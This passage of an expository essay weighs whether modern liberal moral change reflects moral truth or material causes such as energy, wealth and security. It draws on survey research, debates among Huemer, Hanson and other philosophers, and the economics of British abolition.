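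The pattern also depends heavily on a few cases. Countries where farming makes up more than a fifth of the economy mostly have traditional values, but values vary widely among the rest. Bisin concludes that economic development may help to produce secular values but is far from enough on its own.

Values could also be partly a cause of the change in energy capture that Morris uses to explain them. Economists have argued that secure property rights and governments that do not simply extract wealth help countries to industrialise. Values such as hard work and willingness to invest may have helped to create those institutions in England, which in turn encouraged the same values.

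Bisin's other objection is to Morris's assumption that competition will lead societies with the same energy source to similar values. A society can settle into any of several stable patterns. If most people in one country expect wives to stay at home and most in another do not, parents in each may raise their children to fit in. Both patterns can then last for generations, even if the countries use the same energy source. In models of this kind, the pattern a society settles into depends on where it started. This might help explain why Jackson and Medvedev found values in different countries moving apart.

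Morris has a partial reply, since he never claimed that energy explains every difference, and he describes local cultures as producing variations on a few central themes. He also told Wiblin that he considers the correlations very strong, but that people can still argue about whether his causal explanation is convincing. The contrast between foragers and farmers does seem strong, but the correlation is much weaker among industrial countries, which matter most for predicting whether values will converge now.

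### Energy and the rise of moralising religions

Between about 500 and 300 BCE, similar religious and philosophical movements appeared in the river valleys of China, the eastern Mediterranean and the Ganges valley. They included Buddhism, Daoism and Stoicism, and put a new emphasis on self-discipline and often on moral conduct. In *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions* (Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues 2015), Morris and three co-authors asked whether energy capture could explain where and when these movements appeared.

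*Moralizing Religions*, an account reposted on the blog Isegoria, describes how researchers gathered historical and archaeological data on many societies across Eurasia and recorded when moralising religions emerged in each region. They then built a statistical model to predict how likely such a religion was to appear in societies that differed in size, wealth and political complexity. Energy capture was one of the best predictors. The likelihood rose sharply at around 20,000 kilocalories per person per day, whereas population size and political complexity did not explain the timing.

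This supports a link between energy and values, but not quite the one in Morris's book, where energy changes values mainly by making populations larger and forcing them to organise differently. If size and political complexity predict little, energy must have worked in some other way. Baumard and colleagues suggest that greater comfort and safety changed people's psychology. People no longer worried about their next meal can plan further ahead, so self-control and cooperation become more attractive to them.

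Critics questioned both the history and the direction of causation. In Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?*, the anthropologist Barbara King saw no reason to assume that morality and compassion were unimportant in the religions of earlier hunter-gatherers. The biologist Bernard Crespi suggested that religion may have made societies richer by helping people cooperate. Baumard and colleagues find that energy capture rose shortly before the new movements appeared, which counts against Crespi's suggestion. However, dates and energy estimates for this period are rough.

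Other studies point to different causes. Patheos' *Wealth and enlightenment in the ancient world* (2015) describes research linking moralising gods to harsh environments, social stratification and large, complex societies. Stratified societies usually have surplus energy, since the rich can live off other people's work, so these explanations are hard to separate. The study also covers only three main regions, so it has few independent cases, however many societies the data include.

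Even if affluence mattered, it is unclear whose affluence. ProSocial World (2015) suggests that wealth may have supported a new class of scholars, spread literacy among believers, or brought people into contact with strangers. But Morris's own book places many of the founders at the edges of the great empires, in states such as Confucius's Lu. Those places were not necessarily poor, but average regional wealth may be a weak guide to the wealth of the people who first took up the new ideas.

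Greater wealth may not always change values in the same direction. Ancient Origins' *Wealth and Religion Tied through Time* quotes a commentary by the psychologists Konika Banerjee and Paul Bloom, who point out that the richest countries today are the least religious. They suggest that societies may need a certain level of affluence before moralising religions can emerge, but that further affluence may make people more secular.

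## How wealth and security change values

In 1971, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed another material account of value change, based more on security than on energy. He argued that people who have known hunger or war tend to put order, a steady income and loyalty to the group first, while people who grow up taking survival for granted can care more about choosing how to live and have less reason to fear those who live differently.

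Morris argues that values disappear when the people and societies that hold them do badly. Inglehart argues that childhood conditions shape people's values, so a country's values could change even if it had no rivals. His view is closer to that of Baumard and colleagues, who suggest that comfort and safety changed people's psychology in ancient Eurasia.

### Security and the change of generations

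Inglehart's early evidence came from six West European societies, where older and younger people had very different priorities. Inglehart (2007) points out that people born after the Second World War grew up in unprecedented prosperity, and that welfare states made survival feel even more secure. Priorities have been shifting from what he calls "materialist" goals (economic and physical security) to "postmaterialist" ones (autonomy, self-expression and quality of life).

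Young people might become more materialist as they get older. Researchers can check this by following people born in the same years through successive surveys. Looking back over more than 35 years, Inglehart concluded that this method, comparisons of rich and poor countries, and the trends themselves all pointed to a change between generations.

A society's values can therefore change a great deal without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people grow up. Suppose that 20% of people born before 1945 put autonomy first, compared with 50% of those born later. When the older group makes up 80% of adults, 26% of all adults put autonomy first. When its share falls to 30%, the figure rises to 41%. Unlike the change Huemer describes, this one doesn't require reformers to persuade people.

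Generational replacement is too slow to explain the fastest changes. On Jackson and Medvedev's scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 in 2000 to 0.74 about twenty years later. If younger people replaced a third of Canada's adults in that time and nobody else changed their mind, the younger people would have to average 1.05, which is above the top of the scale, even if those they replaced had averaged only 0.3. Many Canadians must have changed their views as adults, whether because of arguments, new laws or gay friends and relatives.

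Inglehart and Welzel (2010) add in *Changing Mass Priorities* that work changes values. Industrialisation tends to make people less religious, but also brings bureaucracy and central authority. In a postindustrial economy, many jobs require people to use their own judgment. These workers get used to thinking for themselves, and then expect more freedom outside work too.

Inglehart and Welzel's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* argues that industrialisation makes democracy possible, but also fascism and communism, and that only the postindustrial phase creates strong popular demand for democracy. This helps explain why the Soviet Union, an awkward case for Morris, industrialised without becoming democratic.

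If security changes values, losing it should change them back. Inglehart and Welzel say this happened in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most of the Soviet Union's successor states during the 1990s. Senegal may be a more recent case. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (2025) compares surveys from 2018 and 2022, before and after the worst of the pandemic. Creativity and concern for the environment already ranked low in 2018, and by 2022 they had become the least preferred values. The theory predicts this, but enjoyment and excitement also ranked low in both surveys, and two surveys in one country can't separate the pandemic's effects from those of everything else that happened in those years. Four years is too short for a new generation to grow up, so if the crisis caused the change, present insecurity affects the values of adults as well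 as children.

### What the surveys measure

Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, completed its seventh round in the early 2020s and has covered almost 120 societies. Researchers in each country gave the same questionnaire to a representative national sample. In the fifth round, researchers in most countries had to complete at least 1,200 interviews. With a simple random sample of that size, a reported figure of 50% would usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure.

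Inglehart simplified the results with factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together and combines them into a few scores. For instance, countries where more people say God is very important in their lives also tend to have more people who are very proud of their nationality. Two such scores accounted for over half of the differences between 43 societies in their 1990 answers to a large set of questions, and the same two emerged from later survey rounds with more countries.

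One score runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to *Inglehart's values*, a list of the questions behind the scores, it combines answers about the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn. The other score runs from survival to self-expression values. It combines answers about how happy people are, whether they have signed or might sign a petition, whether they think homosexuality can be justified and whether they think most people can be trusted. It also includes their top two goals from among keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech.

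Some of the items in self-expression scores are odd measures of values. People may become happier because they have more money, or sign a petition because it has become safe, without changing their minds about what is good. Wealth is therefore linked to these scores partly because it is linked to well-being and political freedom. The question about homosexuality is a much better guide to moral change.

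The answers seem to capture lasting features of countries. Inglehart and Welzel compared the share of people in 22 societies who never or practically never attend religious services with results from the separate European Social Survey, and found a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Countries' self-expression scores in one round had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores in the next. This second correlation shows only that countries keep their positions relative to one another, so the average can still rise everywhere.

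### National income and cultural inheritance

Richer countries have much higher self-expression scores. Inglehart and Welzel report a correlation of 0.81 with income per person across 86 societies, so income statistically accounts for about 66% of the variation. Among the 29 richest societies, the correlation is only 0.43, or about 18% of the variation. Most of the variation among rich societies must therefore come from something else. This does not show that money stops mattering, because correlations usually weaken when the range of incomes is narrower.

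History may also explain some of the differences in values between countries. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) grouped countries into cultural zones, such as Protestant Europe, the Islamic societies and the English-speaking countries. They then measured how much of the variation in values between countries they could explain with economic factors, with cultural zones, and with both.

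| Share of variation explained | Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Economic factors alone | 33% | 76% |
| Cultural zones alone | 56% | 53% |
| Both together | 76% | 79% |

The columns do not sum to the total because the explanations overlap. Protestant Europe is rich and sub-Saharan Africa is poor, so either wealth or cultural heritage could explain much of the difference between them. For self-expression values, adding cultural zones to economic factors explains only 3 more percentage points of the variation, while adding economic factors to cultural zones explains 26 more. Inglehart and Welzel split the overlap equally, which they admit is a very crude solution, and credit economic development with 51% of the variation and cultural heritage with 28%. On the traditional to secular-rational scale, the same method credits cultural heritage with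 50% and economic development with 27%.

History has some specific effects on values. Protestant Europe scores about half a standard deviation higher on both scales than its wealth and freedom from communist rule would predict. English-speaking countries, especially the United States, are more traditional than their wealth would predict. Communist rule left people more secular but more concerned with survival.

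In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) find that members of different religions in the same country differ much less than people in different countries do. They suggest that a religious tradition becomes part of a national culture, which schools and mass media then pass on to everybody, so churches can still have influence where few people attend them. Education does not remove these national differences. On Inglehart and Welzel's map of the two scores, university-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as they are from other Americans.

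In 2005, Inglehart and Welzel also tried to predict a country's position on the map from its income five years earlier, the share of its workers in industry or services, its years under communism and its cultural zone. They tested the formula on surveys from 1999–2001, which covered 12 countries that nobody had surveyed before. On average, the prediction and the actual result fell within a circle covering less than 2% of the map. They also published predictions for about 120 countries before the next round of surveys began, which social scientists rarely do.

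This is an impressive test of where countries stand, but a weaker test of why they change. The predictions relied partly on cultural zones, and Inglehart and Welzel had calculated each zone's effect from earlier surveys of values. Countries keep their relative positions so well that someone with no theory about wealth could have predicted many of the results by assuming that each country would answer much as it or its neighbours had before.

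### Hanson's return to forager values

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that growing wealth changes values, but thinks many of the resulting values are old ones. In *Testing Moral Progress*, a blog post about Huemer's argument, he suggests that fear turned foragers into farmers, and that as wealth reduces this fear, people return to attitudes more like those of foragers.

When a failed harvest or an angry lord could ruin a family, people had good reason to follow farming societies' strict rules about rank and marriage, even if they disliked them. In a rich country the same rules seem less urgent. Morris also thinks that industrial societies returned to some forager values, but he thinks this happened because hierarchy was no longer useful. Hanson thinks people had these preferences all along and are now rich enough to act on them.

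In *Response to Roissy*, Hanson accepts the blogger Roissy's summary of the theory, that liberal values reflect humanity's forager past and conservative values its farming past. Roissy objects that communes built on free love have nearly always failed because people get jealous. Hanson replies that foragers were jealous and choosy too, but changed partners much more often than farmers. He claims only that rich societies have moved in the forager direction, and says they are nowhere near an extreme of free love.

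The theory fits some values better than others. Greater sexual freedom and dislike of hierarchy do look like a return to forager ways, but it is less clear that dislike of violence does. Roissy objected that foragers were more violent than farmers, and Hanson answered that most anthropologists seem to disagree with Roissy about war. If Morris is right that tolerance of violence has fallen at every stage, today's dislike of it is new. Trust in strangers, which is part of the self-expression score, is also hard to trace to foragers, who lived in small bands and dealt with few strangers. Inglehart's theory fits these values more easily because it does not require secure people to want what their distant ancestors wanted.

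The fear explanation also seems to predict that poorer people in a rich society would have more farmer-like values, but Hanson says that people who hold the values of rich nations are not richer than their compatriots on average. He replies that many things vary differently between countries than between individuals. For example, rich people save more than poor people, but rich countries do not save more than poor ones. Richer countries spend a larger share of their income on medicine, while richer people spend a smaller share of theirs.

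These examples show that the pattern is possible, but they don't explain it. Perhaps values depend on the security that everyone in a country shares. Police, hospitals and a welfare state protect poor families as well as rich ones, and children may learn how safe the world is from the whole society, not just from their family's wealth. National wealth would then predict values better than personal wealth does, as both Hanson's and Inglehart's arguments require.

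### Whether national values are becoming more alike

If wealth pushed every country toward the same values, countries should become more alike as the poorer ones caught up. Jackson and Medvedev found that values diverged instead, which challenges the simplest version of the theory. Their finding is also hard to reconcile with Inglehart's view, even though he did not expect convergence. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, quotes him as describing "parallel trajectories", which would leave the gaps between countries unchanged.

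The spread between countries grew most on homosexuality, by 141%. It grew by 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The other three of the seven questions with the strongest trend were about divorce, suicide and abortion. All seven involve a conflict between individual freedom and the demands of a group or tradition. Countries tended to diverge faster on questions more closely related to Welzel's emancipative values, but a question's relation to secular values made no clear difference.

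The survey added countries over the years, and including more varied countries would increase the spread even if nobody's values changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries were further from the global midpoint in both later decades than in the 1990s, so the added countries can't fully explain the increase. But the distance did not differ significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, and on the seven questions with the strongest trend, most of the increase came in the first five rounds. The gap may have stopped growing because poorer countries are beginning to catch up or because countries have settled into lasting differences, and we can't tell which from survey answers up to 2022.

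Values have become more alike among countries in the same part of the world, while regions have moved apart. Jackson and Medvedev measured how well geographic closeness, similar income and other factors predicted that two countries would share values, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. Geographic closeness scored 0.13 in the third round, which included 48 countries, and 0.35 in the seventh, which included 52. Income was the best predictor throughout, at 0.55 and 0.59 in those rounds. Countries with similar religions also had more similar values, after allowing for income and distance. South Korea and Singapore are closer to each other in values than New Zealand and the Netherlands are.

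An earlier study, *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (Kaasa and Minkov, 2020), found more mixed results when it compared 18 countries in 1995–98 and 2010–14. It too found that countries diverged on homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide, even though acceptance of all four grew overall. Countries stayed about as far apart on the importance of religion, work, family, friends and leisure. But they converged on the qualities parents want in their children, moving away from obedience and religious faith and toward independence and responsibility.

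This seems to contradict Jackson and Medvedev's result on obedience. Kaasa and Minkov covered fewer countries and began more than a decade later, so they may have missed the period when countries were diverging fastest. They also compared child-rearing qualities as a group, and countries can grow more alike across the group while diverging on obedience. The two studies' results agree on the moral questions, which matter most for whether values are converging on moral truth.

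Recent work mostly supports the finding of divergence, though much of it relies on the same survey. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved toward more individualistic values between 1960 and 2011, but uses Jackson and Medvedev's results to warn that some cultures seem to be moving the other way. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) is more optimistic and says humanity as a whole is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". That claim is hard to reconcile with the stable averages Jackson and Medvedev found for Asia and Africa on the most divergent questions.

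Talhelm compares Chinese provinces where farmers traditionally grew rice with provinces where they grew wheat. Rice farmers had to share irrigation and exchange labour, and Talhelm argues that this made their regions more collectivistic. He estimates collectivism from census data on things like divorce, living alone and three generations sharing a home. The correlation between collectivism and rice farming was 0.18 in 1982, too weak to rule out chance, and 0.38 in 2020. The economies of rice provinces grew slightly faster than those of wheat provinces over this period, so if growth simply made people individualistic, the difference in collectivism should have shrunk.

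He compares wealth to water on a seed. It gives people the means to live as they already wanted to, so societies that start with different values grow further apart. A study of 80,000 people in 76 countries fits this idea. It found that in richer countries, men and women differed more in traits such as patience, altruism and willingness to take risks.

The Chinese evidence is suggestive, but a correlation can become statistically significant without having changed by a statistically significant amount. Living arrangements depend on housing costs and how many old people there are, as well as on values.

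One of Talhelm's other examples is evidence against his conclusion. In Hong Kong, the share of people who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from 19% to 52% between 2000 and 2021, while in Canada it fell from 53% to 47%. Although the two places moved in opposite directions, the gap between them shrank from 34 points to 5.

The next evidence should come soon from two surveys. The World Values Survey began its eighth round in January 2024 and was due to finish it in 2026, and the European Values Study began fieldwork for its *Survey 2026* in December 2025. If values differ less between countries in these surveys than in earlier ones, that would suggest that the rest of the world has started to catch up.

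### Which way the causes run

Inglehart and Welzel say that their correlations suggest causal links but do not demonstrate them. Hanson argues that wealth is mostly the cause of the change in values. Rich countries have more roads and televisions because they are rich, and few people think that televisions made them rich. Because wealth so strongly influences everything a society does, he expects it to affect values more than values affect wealth. He also says that when a nation has an unusual jump in wealth, its values jump too.

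The comparison with televisions is fairly weak, because values guide how people work, save and govern. In *Measuring the Dynamics of Cultural Values and their Role in Human Development*, Ruck (2019) used survey data from 109 countries and found that the spread of values such as respect for individual rights predicted later economic development and democracy. If that is right, wealth and liberal values are correlated at least partly because the values helped produce the wealth.

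Both could also have a common cause. Inglehart and Welzel discuss work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who concluded that neither economic development nor democracy produces the other, and that both reflect a country's long institutional and cultural history. Education is another possible common cause. Jackson and Medvedev cite research in which people around the world with more schooling had values more like those of Americans. Wealth pays for schools and schooling helps people earn more, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

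Inglehart and Welzel think wealth changes values and the new values bring democracy. They looked for countries where people surveyed in about 1990 valued self-expression more than the existing level of democracy would predict. Those countries made the largest moves toward democracy between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, and the mismatch accounted for about half of the variation in how far countries moved. However, several communist governments had already fallen by the end of 1989, so some people may have answered as they did because they had just become free.

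Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada and Hong Kong to argue that wealth affects values differently in different places. Income per person roughly doubled in both between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Yet each score rose by about half, so in proportional terms wealth could have had much the same effect in both places.

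Their wider results are stronger evidence for regional differences. Richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but wealth and distinctiveness were not significantly related in Asia or Africa. The researchers suggest that growing wealth and power may have led some non-Western countries to affirm their own traditions instead of adopting Western ones.

Oil states are a useful test of whether wealth changes values, because a country's oil does not depend on its values. If money alone made people secular, the Gulf countries should have become much less religious. Jackson and Medvedev point out that religiosity has not declined as Middle Eastern countries have grown richer, and that in some it has risen. They think this may be because Islam became an important part of Arab identity after colonial rule, or because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar have not been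 rich for long enough. Inglehart's theory allows for a delay, because people who grew up poor may keep their values for life. The evidence against his theory would be stronger if the grandchildren of those who lived through the oil boom, who have always been secure, turned out to be just as traditional.

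## Which explanation fits the historical record better

Huemer and Hanson would both expect a society to become more liberal during a long period of growth, but they disagree about what should happen when wealth falls or rises suddenly. If people are learning the moral truth, as Huemer argues, a slump might slow this change but should not undo it. Hanson argues that values follow wealth, so a long enough slump should reverse the change.

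### A fixed target and a moving one

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Score a society's values from 0 for very illiberal to 100 for very liberal. In each generation, values close a fixed fraction *k* of the gap between the present score *v* and a target *T*:

next score = *v* + *k*(*T* − *v*)

With *k* = 0.25, a society at 20 with a target of 80 has a gap of 60, so it moves 15 points and reaches 35.

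On the truth-tracking account, the target is moral truth, which stays at 80. On the material account, the target is whatever values suit the society's current energy and wealth. Suppose growth sets that target at 70, 75, 80 and 85 for the first four generations. After that, either a collapse lowers it to 30 or a boom raises it to 100.

| Generation | Fixed target | Moving target, then collapse | Moving target, then boom |
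|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 52.9 | 70.4 |
| 6 | 69.3 | 47.2 | 77.8 |

After four generations of growth, the scores are half a point apart, too close for a historian to tell which process produced them. Two generations after a collapse, they are 22 points apart. After a boom, they differ by less than 9 points.

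Wealth might also change *k* without changing the target. Rich societies have more schools and more time for argument, so they might learn moral truths faster. A boom would then speed up liberalisation on either account. A collapse would still distinguish the two accounts, because if wealth affects only *k*, then even if *k* dropped to zero, values would stay at 61 instead of falling.

The best evidence would therefore come from liberal societies that became poor and stayed poor for generations, but there are hardly any modern examples. The short slumps that Inglehart and Welzel describe, in the 1930s and in the former Soviet Union, do look like evidence of a moving target. But the United States suffered about as badly as Germany in the Depression and remained a democracy. Germany did return to slave labour, but mostly during the Second World War, after its economy had recovered.

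### Hanson's tests of moral learning

In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson asks what history would look like if people had been learning moral truth rationally. He draws out consequences for the pace of change, the differences between societies and the steadiness of the trend.

Beliefs should change fastest when people are getting the most new information. Huemer says that liberalisation has sped up over the past two centuries, so he needs reason to think that people gained more relevant experience or did more thinking in that time. He could point out that the population grew and that far more people could read, publish and hear from strangers. This is reasonable, but printing and schooling spread along with industrial wealth, so the pace of change fits Hanson's explanation equally well.

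Rational people would also learn from one another. If they know roughly what the rest of the world believes, they should give those beliefs much more weight than their own reflections. Moral learning might then explain why the world's average beliefs change, but not why countries differ so much at any one time. National income predicts many of those differences. Hanson argues that if we need wealth to explain the differences, we may as well use it to explain the change over time too.

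Huemer can reply that people trust their own culture too much to learn from foreigners. But this explains only why countries differ, not why richer countries tend to be more liberal. To explain that, he would have to add that wealth helps people learn, which gives wealth a large part in his explanation.

To illustrate the test about steadiness, suppose someone is 40% sure that slavery is wrong and is about to read a book that will leave them either 70% or 20% sure. If they are rational, they must think there is a 40% chance that they will end up 70% sure, since 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40. If they expected the book to make them surer on average, they should be surer already. A rational person's confidence therefore follows a random walk, in the sense that they can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Moral beliefs, however, have moved steadily in one direction for a long time.

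This objection is weaker than it seems. The person in the example can't predict which way their confidence will move because they don't know whether slavery is wrong. If it is wrong, good evidence will more often support that conclusion. With these numbers, the person then has a 70% chance of ending at 70% confidence, and their average confidence rises from 40% to 55%. Even perfectly rational people can therefore drift toward the truth on a single question.

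Rational people should not make the same kind of mistake on many questions. If they are 90% sure of each of their beliefs, they should be right about nine times in ten. But if liberalism is true, past societies were confidently wrong about slavery, torture, conquest and the status of women, always in the illiberal direction.

Huemer agrees that they were badly biased. He thinks people cling to what their culture taught them and accept only small departures from it. If the evidence supports a score of 80 and each generation moves only a quarter of the way there, scores rise steadily, as in the fixed-target column. Hanson's third test therefore doesn't count against Huemer's explanation, because slow, biased learners would produce a steady trend. But slow adjustment to rising wealth would produce one too, so the trend favours neither explanation.

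Huemer's answer oddly implies that anyone who believes the trend leads toward moral truth can see roughly where it is going and should adopt the values of the next few generations now.

### Why so many values changed together

Huemer has two main replies to economic explanations of liberalisation. First, aristocrats were rich and secure for centuries and were not at all liberal. Second, economic explanations tend to cover one change at a time. Even if industry made slavery less useful, Huemer thinks it would be a great coincidence if other economic causes had led to votes for women and turned people against torture and war over the same few centuries.

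In *Contra Huemer On Morals*, Scott Alexander replies to the argument from coincidence. Berenice, the character who criticises Huemer, compares morality to fashion. Important men in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear neckties, but nobody thinks this shows that neckties are objectively correct. Countries copied the necktie from one another, just as India modelled its parliament on Britain's.

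Clothes have also become plainer in many ways at once. Louis XIV wore an enormous wig, fur robes and jewelled red heels, while Charles de Gaulle dressed much more simply. The dialogue's explanation is that ornate clothes stopped showing wealth once the middle class could afford them, so the rich gave up the wigs, robes and jewels together. A single cause can therefore change many things in a consistent direction without making any of them more correct.

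It is easier to see how wealth leads to plain clothes than how it leads to the abolition of torture, so Berenice suggests some mechanisms. One is that wealth reduces disease. People who live with a high risk of infection may become more suspicious of strangers and stricter about sex, then relax once they have sanitation and antibiotics. Wealth also reduces temptation. A rich person finds it easy not to shoplift because there is little to gain. Similarly, Berenice argues, the American North could easily condemn slavery because its climate was too cold for cotton, while Southerners developed an elaborate racism to excuse a practice that made them rich.

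Huemer doubted that natural selection would give people a gene for becoming liberal in rich societies. Berenice replies that people don't need a special gene to respond to circumstances, such as when they fly because they are in a hurry or take the bus to save money.

Hopster argues that the changes were not independent, which makes the coincidence less surprising. Slavery in the Americas was racist, so arguments against either slavery or racism often worked against both. Oppressed groups borrowed each other's slogans and tactics, and the American Revolution set an example for the French. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations after living through the same world war. Many countries also acquired similar technology, medicine and schools at around the same time. Similar conditions create similar problems, and people often solve them with similar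 moral rules.

If these connections reduce Huemer's nine subjects to three independent changes, the chance of all three moving in a liberal direction would be 1 in 8, not 1 in 512.

But connected changes could all have gone in an illiberal direction. Hopster explains the direction partly by consistency reasoning, in which people try to treat like cases alike. Suppose a dog owner condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat, and a friend asks what the difference is. The dog owner has to find a relevant difference or change one of the judgments. Campaigners against racism and sexism have put similar questions to people who already had the rights the campaigners wanted.

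Huemer objects that logic cannot show that two groups of people are morally alike. He thinks it takes moral intuition to see that there is no relevant difference between them. Hopster accepts that consistency alone does not favour equality, because people can also become consistent by caring about fewer others, and some societies have done so. He thinks historical experience pushed people towards equality, for instance when Europeans reacted against Nazi rule after 1945. A realist could answer that Europeans drew liberal lessons from Nazi rule because they could see that it was evil.

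Hopster also thinks antirealists have an advantage because they can explain moral regress as easily as progress. This advantage is doubtful, because an explanation that would fit any history gains little support from the actual one. His prediction that values should change most when new groups join the moral discussion is more useful. It seems true of women and former slaves. It also fits the many reformers who were demanding better treatment for themselves, rather than experts who had solved a difficult moral problem.

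### Self-interest and Arvan's reply

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a simpler reason why values moved toward equality, which is that most people dislike being pushed around. He accepts a theory that early humans lived under dominant males, much as chimpanzees do, until hunter-gatherers joined forces against them. In every nomadic foraging society anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take orders from other men. Farming created societies too large to run this way, with armies that made rebellion dangerous. But people still disliked oppression and often demanded better treatment when they could.

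This easily accounts for Huemer's rich aristocrats, who had good reason to like a hierarchy that put them at the top. It also explains why revolutions spread. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the colonists did not apply equality to their slaves if they had rebelled because they recognised a truth about it.

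He also doubts that falling violence shows much change in values. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, but nobody thinks Americans used to approve of murder. A warrior from the Yanomamö, a people with an extremely high death rate from war, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies to stop. People may have disliked violence all along but lacked a government strong enough to prevent it.

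Self-interest also helps explain the limits of liberalism. Rich countries accept, at least in principle, that their own citizens are equals, but no mainstream politician proposes sharing a country's wealth with the whole world according to need. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% thought the government spent too much on foreign aid, which takes up less than 1% of the federal budget. Huemer can explain this limit by saying that people have not yet finished overcoming their biases, and Cofnas by saying that foreigners have no vote.

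It is difficult to explain why people campaign for others. Cofnas argues that people naturally empathise with those they know, and that living in a peaceful society makes them more sensitive to suffering. A realist might answer that empathy is how people notice that something is wrong. Cofnas replies that empathy evolved because it helped animals care for relatives and cooperate with partners who would return the favour, so we have no reason to think it detects moral truth.

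That may explain why people can feel empathy. It is less clear that it explains why a manufacturer in Manchester would sign a petition for slaves in Jamaica, who were neither his relatives nor his partners. Consistency reasoning, religion or the kind of moral insight that Huemer describes could have extended his concern far beyond the people he had an evolutionary reason to help.

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of this history but thinks it supports another kind of realism. Arvan agrees that if self-interest and empathy explain why societies became liberal, the change is no evidence for Huemer's kind of moral facts, which do not depend on what anyone wants. But some philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes hold that moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends. Abolishing slavery, for example, benefits slaves and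 also frees slaveholders from the risk of revolt. On this view, if liberal institutions serve nearly everyone's interests in the long run, people will discover moral truths by pursuing their interests intelligently.

Arvan adds that such theories predict how societies become liberal, for instance through bargaining between people who need to cooperate, so historians can test them. But he admits some kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from oppression all their lives. A sugar planter who died rich and untroubled may then have had no reason to free anyone, yet most people would say he did wrong. Arvan can keep the link between history and moral truth only by making moral truth depend on people's interests, which is not the kind of truth Huemer set out to defend.

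### Whether slavery ended because it stopped paying

Abolition is a good case for comparing these explanations because it was a large, well-documented change. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants, whose work Hopster uses, argues that people did not need to discover that slavery was wrong, since critics had disputed its morality long before the abolition movement. He thinks most people lacked a practical idea of how to do without it. Once a market economy offered wage labour as a competitive alternative, abolitionists could argue for a change that people could imagine making.

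The availability of wage labour explains the timing better than Huemer does. If an unbiased person could always see that slavery was unjust, it is puzzling that the early critics persuaded so few people. But wage labour explains only how a society could give up slavery, not why it would want to.

Wage labour did not make abolition seem inevitable, even to economists. According to Quillette's *The Father of Capitalism and the Abolition of Slavery* (2020), Adam Smith hated slavery but thought its general abolition almost impossible. He expected richer societies to buy more slaves because they could afford them. His reasoning was as natural as the opposite expectation people may have today, that wealth would lead to abolition.

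Even abolitionists did not know exactly what would replace slavery. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats emancipation as a set of experiments in places such as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. As a pragmatist, she thinks people can improve their moral principles by trying to live by them, especially if everyone affected helps to judge the results. This plausibly explains how people learned what freedom required, but it explains less about why they ended slavery, since most of these experiments came afterwards.

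The simplest material explanation for abolition is that slavery had become unprofitable. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that the British sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. Most historians now reject the claim about decline. The New York Review of Books describes slavery in the Americas as very productive and profitable, and cites the historian Seymour Drescher, who called Britain's 1807 abolition of its slave trade "econocide".

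*Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, gives some idea of what Britain had to lose. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic. British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. By 1850, after Britain had left the trade and freed its slaves, its share of sugar production had fallen to 15%.

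Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading in slaves. About 5,000 British people died in the effort, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole policy cost about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Norway, the most generous donor of development aid in their comparison, gave 1% of its national income a year between 1975 and 1996.

Very little of that 1.8% was government spending. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols cost 0.05% of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners cost 0.09%. Nearly all the rest is lost trade and more expensive sugar, so it depends on guesses about how British business would have grown if the slave trade had continued. The separate items add up to 1.95%, but Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78%. The difference equals their figure for lost exports to West Africa, which they may have counted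 twice. The cost is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor for abolition to look like a good investment.

This is a serious problem for Berenice's explanation by temptation. Britain had a great deal to gain from slavery and gave it up anyway.

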